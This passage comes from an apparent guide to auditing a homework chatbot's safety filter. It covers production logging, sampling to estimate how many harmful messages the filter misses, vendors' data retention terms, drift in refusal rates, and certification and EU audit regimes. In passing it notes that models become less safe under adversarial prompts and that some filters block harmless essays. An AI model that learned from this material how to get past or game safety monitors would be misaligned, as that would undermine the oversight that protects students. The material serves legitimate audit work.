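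The argument over Study Hours is about what the safeguard should do, so more testing can't resolve it. An auditor can avoid some of these disputes by showing the vendor the account setup and definitions before the test. Common Sense Media showed OpenAI a draft before publication and says that OpenAI had no editorial control. ABC News notes that the group receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Favoritism toward OpenAI is unlikely here because the rating was harsh, but readers should still know about the funding.

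### Child sexual abuse material

Steel and colleagues excluded child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is already illegal, including images made by AI. An auditor who got a model to produce such an image could therefore commit a serious crime, even with good intentions and the vendor's permission. Collecting real images to test a filter would be illegal too.

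In November 2025, the UK government proposed a way for some organizations to do this testing lawfully. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that "authorised testers," including technology companies and child safety charities, would be able to check models before release. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The government planned a group of experts to oversee the work, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025).

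The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but it doesn't give auditors general permission to test. The May factsheet describes a "Technology Testing Defence" that lets a government minister permit relevant organizations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing, but it names no authorized organizations. The UK government left the details to separate regulations and said in a policy paper that it might need the power to fine authorized testers who seriously breach the safety conditions.

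The Act separately criminalizes making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offense as not yet in force. Even so, auditors are not free to test, because the older laws against the images themselves already apply.

Before any such test in the UK, an auditor would need to confirm that regulations are in force and that they cover its organization, the material and the exact test. UK authorization wouldn't protect an auditor from prosecution in another country. Without clear legal authority, the homework company's auditor should mark this category "not tested" and ask the vendor which authorized body, if any, has tested it.

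## Checking the filter's decisions in production logs

Production logs, the records that the chatbot's software makes while students use it, show what happened to real messages, while tests and red-teaming show how the filter handles messages that an auditor sends. Only logs can establish whether the filter was on at a given time, which version and threshold it used, what it did, and how often people overruled it. Someone usually has to read the messages to find out whether the filter's decisions were right.

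### What to record

Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes what the company's filter returns with each request. For each of the four main harms, the customer gets a severity level and a true-or-false value for whether the filter blocked the content. Some optional checks return "detected" and "filtered" as separate values, so the response can show that a check set only to annotate detected an attack but didn't block it. The sample response also contains a request ID, a time and the model's name, but no threshold or filter version, so the homework company has to add those itself.

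| Field | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Message number, time and region | Whether entries are missing, and which regional service handled the message |
| Checkpoint | Whether the filter saw the student's message, the model's answer or both |
| Filter version, or "not disclosed" | Whether the auditor tested the same software |
| Threshold for each category | Whether the agreed settings were in force |
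| Score or severity for each category | How close the message came to a different decision |
| The filter's decision and the chatbot's action | Whether the company's software obeyed the filter |
| Errors and timeouts | How many messages went through unfiltered |
| Any human decision, with the reason | How often people overruled the filter, and why |
| The message, stored separately | Whether the decision was right |

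The decision and the action need separate fields, because a log that records only "flagged" can't show whether the student saw the answer anyway.

Without a record of versions and settings, a customer may be unable to explain a change in a filter's decisions. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported such a case on Microsoft's support forum. Lee's team at LG Electronics used a filter that had blocked two Korean requests for news, one about IT and one about Yemen, as high-severity violence. The same requests later passed with a low-severity warning, although the team said it hadn't changed its settings. Lee asked for a change log. A Microsoft moderator supplied filter settings that blocked the sensitive prompts, and Lee's team accepted that as a solution. The published answer doesn't explain why the severity had fallen. The change may well have been an improvement, since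 asking for IT news isn't violent, but a dated record of the settings would at least have shown whether someone had changed them by accident.

The share of flags that people overrule can also be far lower than the share that are wrong, because most students who get a canned reply will reword the question or give up rather than appeal. Suppose students contest 200 of the day's 24,300 flags and a teacher reverses 150. The company could report that people overruled only 0.6% of flags, even though about 82% of the flags in the running example are wrong.

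### Making alterations detectable

An employee embarrassed by an outage could delete an hour of the log. To make that detectable, the software can calculate a digital fingerprint for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If anyone later edits, removes or inserts an entry, the fingerprints after that point no longer match.

Someone who controls the whole log could change it and then recalculate every fingerprint. The company should therefore send the latest fingerprint each day to the auditor or another outsider, who keeps it. An employee could still rewrite the current day's entries before the company sends the fingerprint, so sending it hourly would be safer.

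This method can't detect messages that the software never logged. The auditor should compare the log with independent counts, such as the number of messages the app received and the number of filter requests on the vendor's bill. If the app received a million messages and the log has 970,000 entries, the missing 30,000 could matter more than any error rate calculated from the rest.

The company will eventually have to delete students' messages, and deleting text from inside the chain would break the chain. The company can instead keep the text in a separate store and put only a fingerprint of it in the log. Short messages are easy to guess from an ordinary fingerprint, so the software should mix a random secret into each fingerprint and delete that secret along with the text.

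The homework company should also log each time someone reads the messages. Anthropic says it logs every time its reviewers open a customer's retained conversation, and that the reviewers cannot suppress or modify the log. The homework company could reasonably promise parents the same.

### Sampling what the filter flagged and what it passed

Reviewers can't read a million messages a day, so they need a sample. The procedure could go like this:

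1. Choose the dates before looking at the results, and check the log's total against the app's own count.
2. Divide the messages into three groups: flagged, passed, and never scored because of an error.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, and record every message's chance of selection.
4. Mix the samples and hide the filter's decisions from the reviewers. Have a second person check every message that the filter seems to have missed.
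5. Scale each group's result up to the size of the group, then add the groups together.

The flagged messages are the easier ones to check. If reviewers read 500 of the 24,300 and find 90 harmful, the filter's estimated precision is 18%, with a 95% range of 15% to 22%, or about 3,600 to 5,300 harmful messages caught per day.

The other 975,700 messages passed. Suppose the reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and find one that is harmful. The estimate is 975,700 / 2,000, or about 490 misses a day, but the 95% range runs from about 12 to 2,700. We calculate this range with an exact method because the Wilson formula is less dependable when the count is this small. If the filter caught 4,400 harmful messages that day, its detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 99.7%. The sample is consistent with a vendor's claim of 88%, but it is too small to rule out other rates in that range.

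Step 4 needs a second reader because wrongly labeling one in a thousand harmless messages as harmful would add about two false misses to this sample.

Reviewers can learn more by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold, where many misses are likely. Suppose the filter blocks at 0.5, and 20,000 of the passed messages scored between 0.3 and 0.5, including the harmful one the reviewers found. They read another 1,000 from this group and find 22 harmful. That suggests about 440 misses in the group, with a range of 290 to 660.

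About 1,960 of the original 2,000 messages scored below 0.3, and none of those was harmful. Even so, as many as 1,800 of the 955,700 passed messages with such low scores could be. To combine the two groups, the auditor measures how far each upper limit lies above its estimate, squares both distances, adds them and takes the square root:

upper limit = 440 + √(220² + 1,800²) ≈ 2,250

| What the reviewers read | Estimated misses per day | 95% range |
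|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random passed messages | 490 | 12–2,700 |
| The same, plus 1,000 from just below the threshold | 440 | 290–2,250 |
| Both samples every day for a week | 580 | 440–950 |

The figures in the last row depend on the filter and the traffic staying the same all week, and on reviewers finding 154 harmful messages near the threshold and two with lower scores. Reading 21,000 messages chosen purely at random would take the same 175 hours, at 30 seconds a message, and give a range of roughly 320 to 1,030. The extra sampling therefore helps, mostly by ruling out very low numbers of misses.

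Some software would give a much narrower range for the second row, about 260 to 620, because the textbook formula treats a group with no misses in the sample as certain to contain none. An auditor who sees a surprisingly narrow range should check whether it was calculated this way.

The design can still miss messages that the filter misclassified with high confidence. A student who writes that her family would be better off without her might score 0.02, and reviewers who read only messages near the threshold would never see hers. Teachers' reports and a second filter can help find such cases, but the auditor can't use them to estimate an error rate without knowing each message's chance of selection. Some filters return only "pass" or "block," leaving no score to sort by. When Microsoft's filter is set to block at medium severity, reviewers can at least oversample the messages it marked "low."

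### When nobody may read the messages

Every step of the sampling procedure requires someone to read what children wrote. The company may have promised a school district that nobody will, or that it won't keep the messages. A vendor that offers zero data retention similarly promises its customers that it will delete prompts and answers once it has processed them.

Vendors keep some customers' messages to look for people who misuse the service, but this monitoring is separate from filtering and doesn't give the customer a log to audit. As of November 2026, OpenAI by default keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days for most of its developer services, or longer if it must to comply with the law or prevent harm. Customers can have their content left out of these logs with OpenAI's approval. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse, and it can withdraw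 a model from this zero-retention arrangement after written notice. Its moderation service keeps no data, so if the homework company uses that service and doesn't log the results, there will be no record to examine later.

Amazon's terms depend on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS must keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. A customer that has chosen zero retention gets an error if it tries to use a Fable model. The setting applies to one region at a time, so the customer has to check each region it uses. According to the European version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, staff may review only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and some large customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until December 31, 2026.

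These terms can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days and have people review it. By November, AWS was keeping the data itself and sharing none of it with Anthropic. An auditor should save a dated copy of the terms along with the logs.

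Under terms published by May 2026, Microsoft may sample a customer's prompts and answers when its systems detect signs of abuse. AI models review the sample first, and Microsoft employees may then review it too. Approved customers can turn off human review and the storage of data for abuse monitoring, though automated review may continue. Auditors can confirm that this storage is off by checking the resource's settings, which show a "ContentLogging" value of "false" only in that case. Microsoft has warned that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

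AI companies are trying to monitor for misuse without having their own staff read customers' logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across many interactions and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage and their staff review the alerts. Anthropic says it keeps data because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. These systems look for things like cyberattacks and stolen passwords, so the homework company can't use them to find out how many messages about self-harm its filter missed.

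The company could keep scores, settings and decisions for a year but delete messages after 30 days, and let a few trained reviewers read a random sample before then. If it can't allow even that, auditors can still use the log to check whether the filter was on, how it was set and how much it flagged, but the audit report should list the miss rate in live traffic as unmeasured.

### Predicting errors without human readers

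A second model could also judge whether the filter was right. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), an October study from Microsoft, tested this on three guard models. The second model received a text and the guard's verdict, but not the guard's internals, and predicted whether the verdict was correct.

Faulkner and colleagues had no labeled production traffic, so they used 13 public datasets instead. They held out each dataset in turn, prepared the second model on the other 12, and tested it on the one held out. Averaged across datasets, the three guards were right on 58%, 68% and 69% of the texts. Assuming that every verdict was correct would give the same accuracy, so these figures were the baseline for the second model.

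The best results came from giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples and asking for its judgment.

| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy of GPT-5.4's predictions | Datasets on which predictions beat the guard's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 82–84% | 10–11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76–79% | 6–8 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 81–83% | 9–10 of 13 |

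The largest gain, just over 25 points, came with the weakest guard. Judging a "safe" verdict to be wrong means judging the text to be harmful, so predicting whether a yes-or-no verdict is correct amounts to classifying the text again. GPT-5.4 is far larger than a small guard, and much of the gain may show only that it is a better filter.

The gains would also be harder to repeat on the homework company's traffic. With Granite Guardian, the two best versions improved on all but two datasets, and one of those two was OpenOrca, the only dataset that Faulkner and colleagues list as benign. Almost all real traffic is harmless. In the running example, the filter makes about 20,500 wrong decisions a day and 979,500 right ones. If the second model mistakenly marked just 5% of the right ones as doubtful, it would produce about 49,000 false alarms a day.

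Privacy rules may forbid even a machine from reading the text. For that case, Faulkner and colleagues converted each text into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, with random noise added to make the words harder to recover. Predicting from these strings changed accuracy by only +0.9, −0.5 and +3.1 points for the three guards.

CorrectGuard is more promising as a way to sort decisions. Faulkner and colleagues used cheaper models that produce a probability to rank the guards' verdicts from most to least trustworthy. With the best model for each guard, they could accept 24% to 36% of the verdicts while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10%. The probabilities were off by at least 20 points on average, and the researchers caution against using the method to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. The homework company could use such a ranking to decide which messages its few authorized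 reviewers read first, in addition to the random sample it uses to measure the miss rate.

### Watching for changes after the audit

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of what can change after an audit. Between July and September 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages about every two weeks, and recorded refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service every week.

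The models' refusal rates changed without announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages about abortion to refusing 20%, or only two pages. Dai and colleagues suggest that the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication may have prompted the changes, but their only evidence is the timing.

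Dai and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation service, the only actual filter in the study, stayed constant between public updates, but they also count 92 pages on which its results differed between collections. The count may include results from an older version of the service that they used for comparison, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of drift in models' own refusals than of drift in hosted filters.

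It also shows why one retest isn't enough. After GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about abortion, the researchers sent several pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker," an unrelated page. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, though it had always repeated that page before.

The homework company can combine this method with its logs by sending the 200 probe messages it already has from the audit through the app each week. Because the probes stay the same, comparing their results with the logs helps show whether a change comes from the filter or from the students' messages.

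| Share of real messages flagged | Results on the probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Students are writing different things |
| Changed | Changed | The filter, its settings or the app's software has changed |
| Same | Changed | The change affects messages that are rare in real traffic |
| Same | Same | No sign of change, though students may have adopted slang that the filter misses |

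Some of the probes should score close to the threshold, because those decisions will change first. The company should also compare the scores themselves, which can shift for weeks before any decision changes.

With a million messages a day, almost any change in the flag rate will be larger than chance alone would explain. If messages were independent, the daily count of 24,300 flags would usually vary by only about 300, but an exam week or a class reading a violent novel could change it by thousands. The company needs alert limits based on several ordinary weeks, and they shouldn't be too tight, because a daily check with a 5% chance of a false alert would produce about 18 a year, and staff would soon start ignoring the alerts.

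After an alert, the company can resend each changed probe ten times, check the logged settings and ask the vendor what it updated. If the filter has changed, the company should repeat the labeled test. If only the students' messages have changed, the company still needs a fresh sample of passed messages, because the old test set may no longer resemble what students write.

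## Judging what a certificate proves

Testing a filter, attacking it and reading its logs all take time, so a vendor may offer the homework company a certificate instead. What a certificate proves depends on what the assessor examined, which is usually one of three things:

- how the vendor manages its AI, such as whether it has a procedure for testing each update
- whether the vendor's controls worked over a period, such as whether staff followed that procedure from January to June
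- how well the product performed, such as whether the filter caught 880 of 1,000 harmful messages

Only a performance test directly checks a claim about detection. A vendor could test every update as its procedure requires and still sell a filter that misses 40% of harmful messages.

### Certificates for management and controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the main audit takes three to more than nine days. Auditors review documents and meet the people responsible for the system. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

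An auditor can do all of this without sending the filter any harmful messages. MLCommons (2026), an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, correctly points out that the standard doesn't specify what to measure to show that a model's risks are acceptable. MLCommons has an interest in saying so because it offers such measurements.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. According to ISO (2025), which publishes both standards with IEC, it adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certifiers. These cover auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest and the length of audits. The rules make a certificate better evidence of how a company manages its AI, but the certificate still doesn't show that the product itself was tested.

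SOC 2 reports cover the controls of service providers such as cloud vendors. The criteria come from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. An accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the provider has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. arc42's *SOC 2* distinguishes Type I reports, which cover the design of the controls on one date, from Type II reports, which also cover whether the controls worked over a period of at least three months, and typically six to twelve.

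Security is the only subject a SOC 2 audit must cover. A vendor can add others, including "processing integrity," which Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance* describes as whether processing is complete, valid, accurate and timely. The auditor judges whether the vendor's controls meet the vendor's own commitments, so even a report that covers processing integrity would help establish a filter's detection rate only if the vendor had committed to a rate and the auditor had examined how the vendor checked it.

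The homework company should ask for the whole report. Vendors can share it with customers, although CPA Practice Advisor (2017) notes that wider use is restricted. The company should first look for the accounting firm's signed opinion. Linford & Co, which performs these audits, describes a vendor that had written its own "SOC 2" and was passing it off as real.

### Schemes that test agents and models

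AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, explains that outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

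The July 2026 text of the standard has a requirement for filtering users' inputs. Under this requirement, a company "should" install automated moderation tools and "may" evaluate the filter's false positives and false negatives. A company could apparently meet the requirement with a filter whose miss rate nobody had measured.

A more useful requirement calls for outside experts to test for harmful outputs at least every quarter, and suggests benchmarks such as ToxiGen. These tests cover the agent's answers, so they wouldn't show how many harmful messages the filter itself caught. ToxiGen is also public, so the agent may have been trained on it.

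AILuminate, from MLCommons, comes closer to a pure performance test. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons has 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. AI models judge the answers, and MLCommons publishes an overall grade and one for each hazard.

The grades compare a chatbot with a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. If the reference gives 240 unacceptable answers to 12,000 prompts, or 2%, a chatbot that gives anywhere from 120 to 360 would be "Good." Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which is fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers, or fewer than 12 in this example. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the first version took its references from the best openly available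 models of modest size, so a buyer needs to know how often those models gave unacceptable answers.

AILuminate tests the whole chatbot, so it doesn't measure a filter's detection rate either, and its grade doesn't account for needless refusals. The safety test consists of single questions, so it can't show what happens when a student keeps rewording one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested became less safe under adversarial prompts. MLCommons has a draft benchmark for such attacks, but doesn't name the models in its results.

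Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 to help companies test their own AI systems. It combines software tests with checks on a company's processes, covers principles such as fairness and robustness, and sets no pass mark. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains it, ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. The pilot produced case studies and lessons about testing, not certificates. The foundation also worked with MLCommons on the French version of AILuminate, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

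| Scheme | Object | Criteria | Tests | Assessor | Duration | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's management of AI | Requirements for policies, risk assessment and review | Document review and interviews | Certification body, under ISO/IEC 42006 | Three years, with yearly checks | Certificate with a scope statement |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | AICPA criteria; only security is compulsory | Review of design; in Type II, evidence that controls worked | Accounting firm | One date, or a period of at least three months | Report with restricted circulation |
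| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and its controls | More than 50 controls in six areas | Control audit and simulated attacks | Auditors accredited by AIUC, and AIUC itself | 12 months, with quarterly tests | Certificate and audit report |
| AILuminate | A chatbot's answers | 12 hazard categories | 12,000 private prompts per language | MLCommons | One test of a named system | Public grades |
| AI Verify | An AI system and the processes around it | Principles such as fairness and robustness | Software tests and process checks | The company, or a tester it chooses | No fixed term | Report that the company may share |

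None of the five certificates gives a filter's detection and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold, but such a certificate is possible. ISO says certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes for certifying AI products. CDT notes that some policy proposals would have independent organizations certify models against specific claims, which is much closer to what the homework company needs.

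### A certificate offered as proof of a detection rate

Suppose a vendor tells the homework company that its filter catches 95% of self-harm messages, and attaches an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued in March 2026. The company may infer that a certification body reviewed the vendor's documents and interviewed its staff, and that, within the certificate's scope, the vendor had acceptable procedures for monitoring its AI, auditing itself and correcting problems.

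Nothing about the 95% can be inferred from the certificate, which may not even cover the filter. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a certificate can cover a single department. If this one covers only the team that makes the vendor's document-search product, the auditor may never have met the team that makes the filter.

The certificate does give the company a reason to expect good records. A vendor with a working management system should be able to find its test report quickly, and if it can't, the company has learned something that the certificate didn't reveal. The company should request these documents next:

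| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Full certificate | Who issued it, who accredited the issuer, and whether it is still valid |
| Scope statement | Whether it covers the filter and the teams and offices that run it |
| Statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor uses | Which controls the vendor excluded, and why, especially any on testing and monitoring |
| Latest yearly audit report | Which problems the auditor found, and whether the vendor has fixed them |
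| Test report for the 95% | The messages, labels, language, settings, date, counts and false-alarm rate |
| Version record | Which version the vendor tested, which version students would get, and what changed in between |

A good scope statement makes the second check easy. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) says the statement should give the organization's role, its activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability. The sample in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* begins with the company's role as a provider of AI services or products. For the homework company, that opening would be too vague unless the rest of the statement named the filter.

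Suppose the test report shows that the filter caught 475 of 500 self-harm messages. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is about 93% to 97%, which is good evidence if the messages resemble what students write and the false-alarm rate is tolerable. The certificate doesn't narrow that range. If the vendor tested version 4 and students would get version 6, the company still needs a new test.

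### The case for certification

Supporters value certificates partly because they let buyers compare vendors. AILuminate does this best, since every chatbot in a given language is tested on the same private prompts. MLCommons's trademark rules also require vendors who advertise a result to cite an official one that MLCommons has published, so buyers can look it up. In February 2026, MLCommons announced plans for a simpler risk label for non-specialists. Google and Microsoft, whose products the label might cover, are among the program's backers, so buyers should watch how MLCommons sets the grades.

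Testing many vendors the same way can also leave the same weaknesses undetected in all their filters. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence." For example, if the vendors' tests all leave out teenage slang, they can all pass with filters that miss it.

Certificates should also save money. If 50 customers each spent 200 hours labeling test messages, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. One shared audit avoids most of that work when the customers need the same answer, such as whether the vendor controls access to stored messages. It saves much less work on testing detection, because a bank and a homework company need different test messages.

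Certification may also make AI products easier to insure. LRQA, which offers assessments for AI companies, reports that AIUC-1 certification "unlocked" an insurance policy for voice agents made by the AI company ElevenLabs. AIUC sells such insurance, and its founders argue that this keeps AIUC honest because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

That incentive is real but incomplete, because an insurer pays only for harm that leads to a valid claim. If a filter misses a message from a suicidal student and nobody sues, the insurer loses nothing. It also has little financial reason to care if the filter blocks harmless essays.

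### Lenient assessors and outdated certificates

Critics fear that vendors will choose the most lenient assessor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that vendors choose their own AIUC-1 auditors, and that auditors who promised "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares its position to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

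AIUC may also help its customers pass. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process in which AIUC's team finds gaps in a customer's controls, helps the customer fix them, and then tests the system. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, and presents this as a convenience. The process may well make agents safer, but the homework company's contract forbids this arrangement because an assessor who has helped fix a system has a reason to find that the fix worked.

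AIUC can be strict or lenient in choosing the attacks, grading the answers and setting the pass mark, although supporters say the tests leave no room for leniency. The description of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder and an auditor from Schellman, reads, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't."

ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger protections on paper. Accreditation bodies assess the certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 includes a mandatory annex on audit time, which should make it harder for a certifier to undercut a careful rival by offering a one-day visit. The certifier BSI lists accreditation from three separate bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

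The most serious recent allegations concern Delve, a startup that automates compliance paperwork. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of producing fake evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations cover SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information-security standard. According to The American Bazaar, Delve replied that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that customers can choose their own auditors, and that the supposed fake evidence consisted of templates.

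The allegations are unproven, and even if true, they concern one company and are weak evidence of how common lenient audits are. Testing certified and uncertified vendors' filters on the same messages would provide better evidence. The case still shows why a buyer should look up the audit firm as well as the vendor. IANS warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face legal liability.

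Critics also object that models change faster than certificates expire. Amazon offered Claude Fable 5 to its customers in June 2026, and by November it also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued in June 2026 would run until 2029. AIUC itself says that a new model version, different safety settings, altered guardrails or a different customer population should trigger a reassessment. New model versions alone could trigger one several times a year for a hosted filter that updates itself.

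This objection is strongest against performance tests. A certificate for good management can remain valid after an update, since it partly covers how well the vendor handles updates, but a measured detection rate applies only to the version tested. The certificate that would help the homework company most would therefore go out of date fastest. Even with AIUC-1's quarterly tests, an update released the day after a test could be in use for almost three months before the next one. A buyer that relies on any performance certificate should require the vendor to announce updates, and should rerun its own probe messages after each one.

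## Using the audits that the law requires

Certificates are voluntary, but the law requires some companies to undergo audits. The first audits under a European Union law appeared in late 2024, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that will require some AI companies to be audited. These audits check whether a company has obeyed a particular law. None of the laws sets a maximum miss rate, so a company can comply while running a filter that misses a lot. A customer can still learn something from the reports, mainly whether a company keeps records good enough to support the figures it publishes.

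### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million users in the EU. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studies the first 19 audit reports and explains the rules behind them. The platform picks and pays its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

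The audit covers many duties, such as assessing risks and explaining moderation decisions to users, plus any voluntary codes the platform has joined. These duties include publishing figures that would interest a filter's buyer, such as error rates for automated moderation and, for the largest platforms, accuracy in each official EU language. But each audit covers one service, not everything its owner sells. For example, Deloitte audited Microsoft's LinkedIn and Bing, and neither is the filter that Microsoft sells to businesses.

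Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance," which means being confident enough to state that the information is materially correct. Under the weaker standard of "limited assurance," an auditor states only that it found no evidence of a material error. Both terms describe how sure the auditor is, not how well the filter works. If a platform truthfully reports that its filter is wrong 20% of the time, an auditor can give reasonable assurance on that figure and conclude that the platform complied.

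For each duty, the auditor gives one of four opinions: positive, positive with comments, negative, or a disclaimer. A disclaimer means the auditor lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion, so a reader shouldn't count it as a pass.

The EU left auditors a lot of freedom. Its detailed rules require them to check that transparency reports contain no material errors, but don't define a material error. Platforms also set many of the benchmarks themselves. For example, the DSA requires platforms to send records of their moderation decisions to an EU database "without undue delay," a term nobody has defined precisely. YouTube's auditor used YouTube's own target of four days and found that 14% of the records missed it.

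### What the first 19 reports found

Zornetta's tables give these conclusions for the three duties closest to a filter audit. The last two duties don't apply to the search engines, Bing and Google Search.

| Duty | Complied | Partly complied | Didn't comply | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on moderation | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Send records of moderation decisions to the EU database | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
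| Report moderators' qualifications, languages and accuracy | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The faults in the transparency reports varied in seriousness. Facebook and Instagram left out some restrictions, such as limits on earning money from posts. X, formerly Twitter, omitted the error rates of its automated systems. Zalando, an online fashion shop, published figures that its auditor couldn't reproduce from the company's own data. LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced its report, so its auditor couldn't tell whether the figures were right.

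Most of the database problems were delays or technical failures. Apple, for example, failed to send some records about removed App Store reviews because of a software bug. In the most revealing case, X reported 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms of service in its transparency report, but none of its records in the database reported the use of automated means. The auditor still found that X had met its duty to submit records. Zornetta and other researchers noticed the mismatch by comparing the two sources, which few auditors did systematically.

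On staffing, Booking.com left out accuracy rates for five official EU languages, and Snapchat and YouTube also failed to give the required figures by language. Amazon broke down its data by store instead of language. X "declined to engage in a live discussion" of its moderators' qualifications and language skills. These gaps matter because a filter or a team of moderators can perform well in English but badly in Polish.

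The audits found that several large companies couldn't support figures they were legally obliged to publish, which is a serious failing. Zornetta's conclusion that auditors found material inaccuracies at nearly all the platforms is a little too strong. AliExpress, TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Search passed the audit of every transparency duty that applied to them, and many of the faults elsewhere were omissions or late submissions rather than wrong numbers.

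The opinions are also a poor way to rank platforms. Across all duties, auditors reached an inconclusive verdict 57 times, and 55 of those came from Deloitte, which did only four of the 19 audits. Deloitte may have been stricter, or its clients may have kept worse records. Each platform had only one auditor, so we can't tell from the reports which explanation is right. Wikipedia was the only platform to pass on everything, but its auditor, Holistic AI, didn't use the assurance standard that most of the others followed. Holistic AI also passed Wikipedia on a duty to use official report templates that weren't yet in force.

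Counting negative opinions can also mislead. Auditors gave none to AliExpress, TikTok, Facebook or Instagram, but they withheld a verdict on between 6 and 19 duties at each platform because the European Commission was already investigating them. A count of negative opinions therefore leaves out the subjects that most worried the regulator.

### Did the auditors test accuracy?

Auditors mostly reviewed the platforms' figures instead of measuring accuracy themselves. They read documents, interviewed staff and compared samples of the published figures with internal data. Zalando's auditor also recalculated figures from the company's data sets. Zornetta found little evidence of independent testing beyond what the platforms provided, and described no case in which an auditor labeled a fresh sample of posts to measure a filter's error rate.

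Recalculating a figure is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes in the underlying decisions. For example, if a platform bases its error rate on successful appeals, an auditor who recounts the records will get the same rate, which omits every wrong removal that nobody appealed.

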